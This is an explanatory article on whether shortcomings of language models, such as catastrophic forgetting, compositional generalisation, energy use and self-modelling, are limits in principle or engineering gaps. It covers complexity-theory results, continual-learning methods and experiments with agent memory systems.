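# Continual learning, compositionality, energy use and self-modelling in AI: limits in principle or engineering gaps?

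## What are the four shortcomings, and what would make one a limit in principle?

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks that generate text by predicting what comes next. These systems share four shortcomings. They mostly stop learning once their developers release them, and they sometimes fail to combine things they handle well separately. They draw far more power than a brain. They have only partial knowledge of themselves, and little of it persists from one session to the next.

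Researchers disagree about whether these shortcomings are limits in principle or engineering gaps. A limit in principle follows from physics, mathematics or a fixed feature of the design, so no amount of effort can remove it. Better methods, more resources or more data can close an engineering gap without changing the basic design.

### How a language model works

A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input. Text enters as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network turns each token into a row of numbers and passes the rows through a stack of layers. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer first uses attention to mix information between positions. For each token, attention scores the relevance of the tokens before it and takes a weighted average, so "river" can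 determine the meaning of "bank" a few words later. A second operation then works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Each run from input to next token is called a forward pass. The software adds the new token to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes.

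Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, divides the training of such a model into pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights step by step to reduce its error in predicting the next token across a huge collection of text. In post-training, they may train the model on answers that people wrote, and then on people's rankings of the model's own answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, these two stages took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total arithmetic), compared with 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3. A newer method rewards the model whenever an automatic check finds its final answer correct. During such training, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

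Then the developers freeze the weights. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) treat this as part of the ordinary description of the architecture, in which the weights are set during training and don't change during use. The text in the context window, which is all the text the model can take into account at one time, changes from one request to the next. They give 256,000 tokens as an example of the window's size.

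A model with frozen weights can still behave in new ways. In in-context learning, it picks up a task from instructions or examples in the context window. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test without examples and 71.2% with them, using the same weights. A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the input, so later steps can build on it. On a set of school mathematics problems, the score of Google's PaLM rose from 17.9% to 56.9% when its prompt included worked reasoning.

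The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It stores notes, runs tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, and selects what enters the context window. Most "AI agents" consist of a frozen model and a harness that calls it repeatedly.

### The four shortcomings

Continual learning means improving with experience while keeping earlier abilities. A new bookkeeper who hears once that a certain client pays in euros will get that client's invoices right for years. A language model given the same correction gets them right until the session ends, because the correction was in its context window and its weights never changed. The next session starts without the correction unless the software around the model saved a note. The developers could train the model further on each day's corrections, but a network that trains on something new tends to lose earlier abilities, often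 sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts learned separately. Anyone who can look up an employee's manager in a staff list can also find the manager's manager's manager without practising that question. Neural networks do not automatically acquire this ability. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small Transformers from scratch on roughly similar chained look-ups. The networks learned a single look-up, managed two in a row only on the shortest inputs, and never learned three. They had only four layers and were tiny compared with a commercial model, so the result shows where the difficulty lies but not how far it extends to larger models.

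Energy use is the most straightforward of the four shortcomings. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and needs little more when doing arithmetic. A single chip used to run language models can draw several hundred watts, though it serves many users at once, and a large model needs many chips. Harder questions also take more tokens, and each token requires its own forward pass. On one collection of 2024 competition problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of working on average and solved 61.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

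A self-model is a system's internal representation of its own states, abilities and situation. Persistence means carrying state, aims and self-description over from one session to the next. A good plumber knows that she can't fix gas boilers, declines the job, and still remembers declining it a month later. Language models do some of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who described a Stanford mathematician sending him the same unsolved problem after every release of a reasoning model and getting a wrong answer each time. In the summer of 2025, a newer model still could not solve the problem, but it recognised that it couldn't. This is one anecdote from an interested party. Even so, the model's weights would not have recorded the attempt, so a new session would have had to discover that limit again.

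### Five things "cannot" can mean

People use "AI cannot do X" for claims of very different strength. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), a paper on why language models fail to produce scientific data beyond their training, gives a typical list of constraints that it says derive from the architecture: models cannot plan or backtrack within one forward pass, they encode the gaps in their data, they have no representation of their own knowledge or uncertainty, and they are subject to the limits of computability. Only the first clearly derives from the architecture. The gaps come from the data, the limits of computability apply to every computer, and whether a model represents its own uncertainty has to be tested by experiment.

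In its strongest sense, "cannot" means that no physical system can do X. One example from mathematics is BB(230), the largest number of steps that any of the simplest computing machines with 230 internal states takes before stopping, when started on a blank tape. Machines that never stop are excluded, so BB(230) is a definite number. In October 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reported a proof by Elliot Glazer that the standard axioms of set theory do not determine its value, so no human or machine reasoning from those axioms can prove what it is. Ten years earlier, Aaronson and Adam Yedidia could show this only for machines with 8,000 states. AI-assisted work has since lowered that figure, so better AI has tightened the limit. An example from physics is the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given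 temperature.

Only a proof or a very well-tested physical law can support the claim that a shortcoming is a limit in principle, and one working counterexample refutes it. The counterexample need not be a computer. People keep learning for decades with brains that use about 20 watts, so continual learning and low energy use are both physically possible.

A weaker claim is that no system of a given design can do X, whatever its size. For example, suppose a system is given a shuffled list of arrows that form two chains and must find where each chain ends. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves, assuming an unproved conjecture, that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes no intermediate steps cannot do this for chains of every length. A single success would again refute the claim, but only if the system had the design in question, so a person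 who can trace the arrows is not a counterexample. The exact wording of such a theorem also matters. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory, describes the first lower bound for many-layered Transformers that needs no unproved assumption. Under this bound, a network with L layers must grow wider, at a polynomial rate, as the input lengthens if it is to apply L functions in sequence. This does not rule out the task for a network that is wide enough.

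Sometimes a network's design allows it to do a task, but training never finds the solution. Altabaa and colleagues trained small Transformers to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. With strings of eight bits and 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training examples stayed between 49.7% and 59.1%, little better than guessing. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this more to optimisation than to any inability of the network to represent the answer. Another of their tasks gives clearer evidence. Small Transformers failed to learn whether a given link appears in a list of links when the training signal covered only the final answer, but they learned it when the signal covered every link. Evidence that training is the obstacle has to come from experiments like this, which keep the design fixed and change the data or the signal. A proof about what the architecture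 can express has no bearing on whether training will find the solution.

Other claims are about trade-offs, where a system cannot fully have two good properties at once. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a theorem that four desirable properties of a question-answering system cannot all hold when its components hold conflicting knowledge. Such a theorem is only as relevant as its model of the system, and this one models an auction in which the components bid for the next token. Without a theorem, the evidence for a trade-off is that the best systems improve on one property only by getting worse on the other, and a new system can break that pattern. DeepMind's Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of its predecessor Gopher and was trained with the same amount of compute. It took less compute to run and scored higher on a broad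 knowledge test, 67.6% against 60.0%, so Gopher had not been at the frontier.

The weakest claim about a missing capability is that nobody has built it yet. In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude did not succeed, though it improved a known bound on a related problem. A failed benchmark supports only a "not yet", because it tests one model with one prompt on one date and doesn't show whether the design, the training or the effort was at fault. Failures that persist through several generations of models and a hundredfold increase in size are stronger evidence of a limit in principle, but still not proof.

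A shortcoming is a limit in principle if it holds for all physical systems or for a particular design. It is an engineering gap if AI systems have not overcome it yet. A failure of training is usually an engineering gap too, because new data or a new training signal can address it without changing the design. Trade-offs can be either kind of shortcoming.

### Proofs that rest on unproved assumptions

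The proof about the two chains of arrows works only if two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1, are different. TC0 contains the problems that circuits with majority-vote gates can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input. NC1 lets the depth grow slowly with the length of the input. Known results place a single pass of a Transformer, at realistic numerical precision, in TC0. Most experts treat NC1 as the larger class, but nobody had proved this when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote their survey in August 2026.

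A result on compositionality depends on the same assumption. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) studies the task of working out a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts, following the grammatical tree. This task is at least as hard as any problem in NC1. The paper concludes that if TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1, a pure Transformer cannot learn the task in a way that carries over to longer sentences, even if it writes out intermediate steps.

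Researchers had reason in 2026 to take such provisos seriously. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed around 25 years ago, was in effect the claim that certain logic puzzles need time that grows exponentially with their size. Hundreds of studies relied on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). In October models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Aaronson gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n variables, which is enormous but less than exponential. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimated that about 50 of his own papers might need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. A stronger version of the hypothesis, on which some proofs about how much computation attention needs had relied,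 was refuted too. The theorems built on these assumptions have not become false, but they have lost their support, and someone will have to prove or disprove their conclusions afresh.

The remaining assumption behind the Transformer proofs is that TC0 and NC1 differ. Ryan Williams of MIT, a leading researcher in the field, once gave this a 50% chance of being true, compared with 70% for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces his estimates. These are one expert's hunches, and other theorists would put the 50% figure much higher.

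Impossibility proofs can also fail in a simpler way, by making an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for a problem. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, raised this objection to a published article that claimed to show that SAT, a famous logic problem, needs exponential time. Ruling out every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, is the hard part of any such proof and the first place to look for a mistake.

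### The bare model and the whole system

A bare model is the frozen network and its forward pass. A whole system adds the written steps, the harness and the tools, and much that is true of the bare model is false of the system. Türkoğlu describes an experiment by Lewis and colleagues with a model that looks things up in an index of Wikipedia before it answers. With the 2016 index, it correctly named 70% of the world leaders of 2016 but only 4% of those of 2018. When the researchers swapped the index, the answers changed, although nobody had retrained the part that writes them. The weights cannot contain what happened after training, but a system with an up-to-date index can still tell a user who the president is.

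Written steps also extend what a Transformer can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Transformers with an idealised form of attention can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, provided they can write a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. With only a logarithmic number of steps, they stay within the complexity class TC0. Experiments broadly agree. Altabaa and colleagues switched off reasoning in five commercial-scale models and found that they failed most of the tasks as the inputs grew. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on solved most of the tasks up to the largest size tested.

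In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) start from the amount of computation a language model performs when it runs. They conclude that beyond a certain complexity, neither models nor agents can carry out tasks or check the results. This is roughly right for one forward pass, which does a bounded amount of arithmetic on an input of a given length, but it does not follow for an agent, which can take a million more passes, or write a program and run it. In Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis, about 60 copies of Claude ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts, producing 31 million output tokens over two sessions by Anthropic's count. A bound on a single pass has little bearing on what that system could find, though its energy use depends heavily on the number of tokens.

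When a system overcomes a limit, it also matters which part of the system is responsible. Systems that combine a network with a hand-written grammar do better on tests of compositionality than pure Transformers do. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* attributes this to the symbolic part evaluating the tree, so that the network never has to learn the hard part of the task. The network itself may therefore be no better at handling new combinations than before, even though the whole system is.

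Tools can also move a weakness elsewhere. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) surveys models that pass scheduling and routing problems to exact solvers. The solver does the search well, so the main difficulty becomes stating the problem correctly. In one evaluation, programs written by DeepSeek-V3.2 led the solver to a feasible answer 91.1% of the time but described the intended problem correctly in only 0.5% of cases. For an earlier Claude Opus model, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%.

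## Why do neural networks forget, and is forgetting unavoidable?

A network uses the same weights for every task, so a change that corrects one answer can spoil another. For example, a network might multiply its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then add the results. Task A has one example, the input (1,1), with the right answer 2. Task B has the input (1,0), with the right answer 3.

Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. The weights start at (0,0), and training on task A raises both equally until they reach (1,1) and the network outputs 2. In task B the second input is 0, so training changes only w₁, which rises from 1 to 3. With weights of (3,1), the network is correct on B but outputs 4 on A instead of 2.

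The network had enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (3,−1) would give 3 − 1 = 2 on A and 3 on B. Training did not reach those weights because nothing in task B's data pushes w₂ down, and the error on A no longer affected the updates.

How much training on B harms performance on A depends on how much the two inputs overlap. If A's input had been (0,1), w₁ would not have affected A's answer, and the network would have kept both skills. Roughly the same holds for small updates in a real network with many layers, except that the overlap that matters is between the tasks' gradients. A task's gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises its error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Researchers call it gradient interference when a step that lowers the error on one task raises it on another.

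### Replay and protected weights

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989, and many researchers came to think it inevitable in neural networks. The obvious remedy is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the training on the new one. In the example, if the network with weights (3,1) is trained on A again, its answer is at first too high by 2, so training takes 1 off each weight, giving (2,0). Training on B again then gives (3,0), and the answer on A is now only 1 too high. Further rounds lead to (3,−0.5) and (3,−0.75). Each round halves the error on A, and the weights approach (3,−1).

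Andrew Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* links replay to a theory of human memory in which the hippocampus stores an experience quickly and the cortex learns it slowly, mixed in with others. The old objection to replay is that the number of stored examples grows with the number of tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, judged replay impractical for large numbers of tasks and instead protected the weights that mattered most for earlier ones. They took the idea from experiments on mice, in which learning a skill enlarged particular synapses for months and reversing the enlargement erased the skill.

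Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty while the network trains on task B:

L(w) = L_B(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, aᵢ is the value that weight i had after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ measures how much weight i mattered to task A. It comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, and near a good solution it equals the curvature of A's error as weight i changes. Each penalty acts like a spring that pulls a weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that mattered more to task A.

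The two-weight network shows the weak point. If the error is half the squared difference from the right answer, both F values are 1. With λ = 1, task B pulls w₁ towards 3 while the spring pulls it back towards 1, so it settles at 2. Nothing pulls on w₂, so it stays at 1. The weights (2,1) give 3 on A and 2 on B, where the right answers are 2 and 3. A stiffer or looser spring only shifts the error from one task to the other, because the two outputs' distances from the right answers always add up to 2.

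Task A constrained only the sum of the weights. If the penalty is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² instead, the network can raise w₁ without penalty as long as it lowers w₂ by the same amount, and training ends at (3,−1) with both answers right. But this kind of penalty needs an entry for every pair of weights, or about 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept only the diagonal entries, one per weight.

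The shortcut does better in large networks than in this tiny one, because many settings of a large network's weights solve a task equally well, and one of them probably lies close to the old solution. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed order for each new task. Plain training lost the earlier tasks. Springs of equal stiffness preserved the first task fairly well but left too little freedom to learn the second, while springs weighted by importance let the network learn a long sequence with only a modest growth in errors. In another test, agents learned ten Atari games in turn, with each game's score capped at 1 for human-level play. Plain training never got the total above 1, while elastic weight consolidation produced agents that could play several games. Those agents also replayed their recent play and had a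 few weights reserved for each game, so the springs were not solely responsible for the result.

### What the proofs assume

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, worked out what a method would need in order never to forget. Each task has a set of weight settings that are good enough. For task A above, this set is the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, and for task B it is the line w₁ = 3. A learner that never forgets must always choose a setting that is good enough for every task so far, which here is the single point where the lines cross. It sees the tasks one at a time and may carry forward any extra information.

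Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the range of possible tasks, such a learner needs perfect memory. It must be able to reconstruct, from what it carries forward, which settings satisfy all the past tasks. The weights (1,1) alone are not enough for this, because many different lines pass through that point, but one stored example of task A is enough. The theorem therefore does not rule out a learner that keeps its data, and Knoblauch and colleagues use it to explain why methods that store or reconstruct old examples had beaten weight penalties in comparisons.

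They also prove that finding the common setting is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The proof covers a learner that must succeed on every possible sequence of tasks, including very awkward ones. It is less persuasive for the example they give, a linear model whose errors must stay within a fixed tolerance. A learner that has kept the training data can find suitable weights for that model by linear programming, for which fast algorithms exist.

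Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, prove that continual learning can require memory that grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Their learner meets k tasks once each, in order, and can draw unlimited examples from each task while it lasts. A single rule fits all the tasks, and the learner may make errors on up to a fraction ε of each task's examples. For some families of rules, it needs memory proportional to k·d·b/ε bits, where b is the number of bits in one example and d (the VC dimension) measures how rich the family of rules is.

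Writing down one rule takes only about d·b bits, but finding it in a single pass takes on the order of k/ε times as much memory. Keeping about d/ε examples from each task would take roughly the same amount, so in the worst case no one-pass method uses much less memory than storing a sample from every task does.

The memory requirement falls sharply if the learner can go through the sequence repeatedly. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that makes c passes and needs about (k/ε)^(2/c)·d·b bits, times some smaller factors. With 1,000 tasks and a 1% error, k/ε is 100,000, and ten passes reduce the (k/ε)^(2/c) factor to 10. A company that has kept its training data can make as many passes as it will pay for. The bound does constrain a device with a small fixed memory that sees each experience once, but even there it concerns the hardest families of rules. Chen and colleagues also remark that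 deep learning has already contradicted earlier predictions from this branch of theory about which problems are intractable.

### Networks that stop learning

A network that remembers everything is still a poor continual learner if it can no longer learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Richard Sutton, a prominent critic of current methods. The researchers paired up the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of tasks such as telling cats from houses. For each pair, they trained a network with 250 passes through 1,200 small images, tested it on 200 others, and moved on to the next pair.

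The tasks do not get harder, so a falling score means that the network has become worse at learning. Networks that scored up to 88% on early tasks had fallen to about the level of a linear classifier by the 2,000th, and some fell below it. The 2023 preprint of this work reported a fall from 89% to 77%. The same thing happened to a simulated ant learning to walk. When the friction of the ground changed every 2 million steps, the ant did worse after each change. With constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then its performance collapsed. The data it learns from change with its behaviour, even in a fixed environment.

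Inside these networks, many units became inactive and the rest grew more alike. Dohare and colleagues counter this with continual backpropagation, which adds a slow replacement of units to ordinary training. The algorithm scores each unit by a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. At each step it resets a tiny fraction of the lowest-scoring units, giving them random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights so that they do not disturb what the network already computes. Because reset units score zero at first, the algorithm does not reset them again for a set number of updates.

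In one test, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of image, five more at a time, with the earlier images still available. By the end, a network trained in the ordinary way had fallen 5% behind one retrained from scratch. Continual backpropagation removed the gap. In a layer of 512 units, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates and protected new units from replacement for their first 1,000 updates.

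Dohare and colleagues conclude that loss of plasticity is not intrinsic to deep networks, and their results support that. The evidence is weaker for their claim that lasting learning needs a random component as well as gradient descent. L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight towards zero and adds no randomness, kept a network improving over at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks. It did less well on the ant task with constant friction, where the weights became too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour.

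They judged a systematic study of large language models too expensive. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (October 2026) tested a related effect, in which early training data hampers later learning, on Transformers with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. Some models spent the first half of training on English, others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. All of them then trained on a mixture that was three-quarters English. At every size, models that had not started on English ended with a higher error on English than those that had.

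Part of that gap may simply reflect the share of training spent on English, which was 87.5% for the first group and only 37.5% for the second, although Harwani and Zheng report that each phase was long enough for the models to have largely converged. They found clearer evidence that the order of training matters when they replaced 30% of the updates throughout training with English text that would otherwise have come later. At a billion weights, this lowered the error on English and the combined error on both kinds of data. The original order had therefore wasted some of the models' capacity, and a simple change to the schedule recovered part of it.

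In a separate set of small image classifiers, Harwani and Zheng widened the network without changing the data, and the gap shrank sharply. In the language models, they increased the data along with the size, and the gap persisted. Spare capacity relative to the data seems to matter more than size itself.

### Do larger models forget less?

Much of the early work on forgetting used small networks that started from random weights. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) summarises several later studies in which scale and pretraining reduced forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues found that pretrained models forget less as they grow, perhaps because their representations of different inputs overlap less. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that wide networks forget less than deep ones with the same number of weights. Lampinen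 argues that developers train language models in successive stages on very different data, which would not work if interference were as severe as in the old experiments.

Other results suggest that larger models do not always forget less. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites a study of language models with 1 to 7 billion weights in which the larger ones forgot more. In *RL's Razor* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of a new task) improved accuracy on science questions but weakened older abilities, and this trade-off was the same at every model size. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reviews one study in which scale helped only pretrained models and another in which longer training removed the benefit. By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune,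 Grangier and colleagues, 2025) found that small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones kept more.

Some of this conflict comes from what the experimenters held fixed. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, gave models of very different sizes the same 40 million tokens of new text, mostly Korean, and measured how much worse they became at predicting the old kinds of text. The prediction error of a model with 410 million weights rose by 0.66 nats, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about half. The error of a model with 12 billion weights rose by only 0.10 nats, but this model had received about a thirtieth as much new text per weight. In a longer run, the larger model's forgetting rose from 0.044 nats after 40 million tokens to 0.076 after 160 million, less than doubling with four times the text.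 Han and colleagues call forgetting in large models "deferred rather than absent", which would also explain why longer training can cancel the advantage of size.

They also traced where the damage happens. The last layer of a language model holds one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and that row determines the token's score. During training on Korean, an English token such as "river" is almost never the right answer, so each step pushes its score down slightly. But Adam, a widely used training algorithm, divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, which turns these tiny, steady pushes into nearly full-sized steps.

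The division has a safety term, ε, normally 10⁻⁸, which stops the divisor from reaching zero. With this value, a weight with a steady gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ moves at 5/(5+1), or 83%, of full speed. Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the last layer only, which cuts the same weight's speed to about 0.05%. The change barely affects weights with much larger gradients. Across seven combinations of model and size, the higher ε removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting without impairing the learning of Korean. In one model, adding 1% of replay raised the reduction to 80%.

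Changing one constant in the training software removed much of the forgetting in these experiments, so that part probably came from the optimiser rather than a limit in principle. This fix works only when the new text leaves much of the old vocabulary unused. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on English instructions, the forgetting occurred mainly in the earlier layers, where the same weights hold both old and new knowledge. Slowing updates to those weights reduced forgetting in both models they tried, but it also slowed learning in one of them. Repairing the last layer after training recovered less than 5% of what was lost.

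### Room to learn and a reason to remember

Size also affects what a network retains during ordinary training, when common and rare tasks are mixed together. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain this through the leftover error on common tasks. A wide network soon reduces this error to almost nothing, so the common tasks then barely change its weights. A narrow network never quite learns the common tasks, so their errors keep changing the weights and overwrite whatever it has just learned from a rare task.

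To test this, they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then reintroduced it, keeping its overall frequency constant. Narrow networks learned a little of the task each time it appeared but forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained what they had learned and built on it. The same pattern appeared in language models of 4 million to 4 billion weights, which Huang and colleagues trained on ordinary text with invented tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. In the simplified experiments, even the narrow networks could learn each task when trained on it alone, so they did not fail because they were unable to represent the solution.

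The two-weight network showed that a network can forget even when it has room for both tasks, so training must also hold the old answers in place. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) separated these two requirements in *Forgetting in Language Models*, using a language model's ability to write its own replay data. Before training on something new, they froze a copy of the model and sampled text from it. During training, they penalised changes in the model's next-token probabilities on that text. This is as if the two-weight network could produce the example "(1,1) gives 2" from its own weights before task B began.

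A small model learned addition, reversing digits, sorting them and a variant of addition, one after another. Under plain training it lost the earlier skills, but with self-generated replay it kept them all. The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion weights. Marek and colleagues taught it Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, using around 200,000 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the penalty on self-generated text almost eliminated the drop.

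Outsiders who adapt a published model rarely have its original training data. If the model can regenerate something like that data, they can use the output for replay, which removes much of the objection that replay requires storing old data. This is consistent with the memory theorems, because the weights still hold a usable record of the old data.

That record takes up space, and language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. Marek and colleagues filled a model with 6 million weights by training it on 17,000 tokens per weight, mostly of English. When they then taught it Spanish, its English got somewhat worse each time its Spanish improved, with or without replay. A model of the same size that had seen only 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. Forgetting is unavoidable for a full network because it has no room for both the old and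 the new knowledge. This matters in practice because developers train small models that are cheap to run on far more tokens per weight than larger ones, sometimes as many as 60,000.

Smaller training steps also caused less forgetting, but learning the new material took proportionally more of them, and below a certain size, shrinking them further didn't help. Replay allowed large steps without the forgetting they usually cause. Across the models that Marek and colleagues compared, replay reduced forgetting far more than increasing model size did, though larger models still forgot less than smaller ones that started at the same quality.

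These experiments help reconcile the conflicting reports about model size. Spare capacity makes a joint solution available, like (3,−1), and reduces interference as training moves towards it, which helps large pretrained models that receive a modest amount of new data. Plain fine-tuning for high accuracy on one new task does nothing to preserve old answers, whatever the model's size, and under those conditions the trade-off in *RL's Razor* did not improve with scale. The study in which larger models forgot more is harder to explain. Its result may reflect its training settings, since a step size that suits one model can be too large for another.

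The main remaining uncertainty is what happens over long sequences of tasks. Nearly all the experiments by Marek and colleagues involve a single new task, and most use models with 46 million weights or fewer. The researchers name loss of plasticity as a possible problem when more tasks follow. A short test could easily miss it. In the image experiment by Dohare and colleagues, the continually trained network initially outperformed the one retrained from scratch and fell behind only after 40 categories.

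## Can notes, retrieval and long contexts replace learning?

A network whose weights never change cannot forget what they hold, so one way round forgetting is to leave the weights alone and keep new lessons outside the network. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, cover both options with a single update rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θₙ denotes the weights after n updates, sₙ what the system stores outside them, and eₙ new experience, such as a record of the agent's actions and the feedback on them. Uₙ is the procedure that uses this experience to update θ and s. Further training changes θ. If the weights are frozen, θₙ₊₁ = θₙ, so anything the system learns has to be stored in s, in practice as files that the harness keeps. Those files have no effect until the harness copies some of their contents into the context window.

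### Where a lesson can go

The simplest way to store the earlier correction, that a certain client pays in euros, is in a file of notes. At the end of the session, the harness prompts the model to write down information that later sessions will need, and the model adds a line about the client. The harness then pastes the file into the start of every later session. The notes take up space in the context each time, whether or not they are relevant, so this method suits a small number of short facts.

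Larger collections need retrieval. The harness keeps documents on disk and gives the model a search tool. The model writes a query, a program ranks the documents, and the harness copies the best few into the context. A common ranking formula, BM25, scores each document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. The collection can be as large as the disk, but a search for "currency" may miss a page that mentions only euros. Retrieval also helps only if the model runs a search.

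A skill file holds a procedure, such as the steps for closing the month's accounts, and may include a script to run. Typically, the model's context contains only the file's name and a short description until the model opens the file.

The last method, compaction, is for sessions that outgrow the window. The model writes a summary, and the harness replaces the earlier conversation with it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a measurement by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts in the context and silently dropped instructions about how to behave. Researchers have also tried compressing the numbers a model computes while reading, so that a short block of them replaces a long document.

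A harness can keep a transcript of everything, so the memory bounds that Chen and colleagues proved for continual learners hardly constrain it. The difficulty is getting the right few thousand tokens into the context window when the model needs them.

### Learning from corrections at work

Tablan and colleagues tested how much a frozen model gains from the kind of feedback a business already produces. They work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested. Their agents handled 97 banking tasks, each a conversation with a simulated customer. A task counted as solved only if the bank's database ended in exactly the right state. All the agents could search about 700 policy documents.

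One version had no other memory. A second, "experience", learned after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. A third, "instruction", also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. After each conversation, the two learning versions had a separate turn to write one rule, of the form "when the customer asks for this, do that", together with the question that a future agent might search for. After a failure, the experience version could record only what to avoid, because it didn't know the right action. The harness never inserted these rules into later conversations, so the agent had to search for them.

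Each version attempted each of the 97 tasks four times, trying all of them once before repeating any. With Mistral Large, an open-weights model, the average success rate over the four attempts was 0.064 without memory, 0.103 with experience and 0.170 with instruction. On the first attempt, the three versions were about level, solving 6, 5 and 9 tasks respectively. On the fourth, the experience version solved 14 and the instruction version 23, while the version without memory stayed about the same. Of the 84 tasks that the version without memory never solved, the instruction version solved 22 at least once and the experience version 5.

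The agent sometimes failed tasks it had already solved. After passing a task, the experience version passed the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% for instruction, though the interval for this gap is wide, from 2 to 47 percentage points. One likely reason for the gap is that experience can only reinforce solutions the agent found itself, which tend to be for tasks within its reach. Instruction adds harder tasks, where the agent has to find someone else's solution in the store and apply it correctly.

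With instruction, Mistral Large still failed 74 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempt, although it had received the correct actions after every earlier failure. Missing knowledge probably explains only part of this, since Tablan and colleagues report that the best models score only about 40% on this benchmark even when the documents they need are already in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, did more with the same kind of notes. It averaged 0.248 without memory and 0.397 with instruction, and it solved 48 tasks on its fourth attempt.

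These gains came from repeating the same tasks, with some variation in how the customer behaved. By the end of the first round, the store held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet first attempts went no better than they did without memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule. The experiment is good evidence that a frozen model can learn to handle a recurring situation, but no evidence that lessons from one job help with a different one.

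### Does experience help with new problems?

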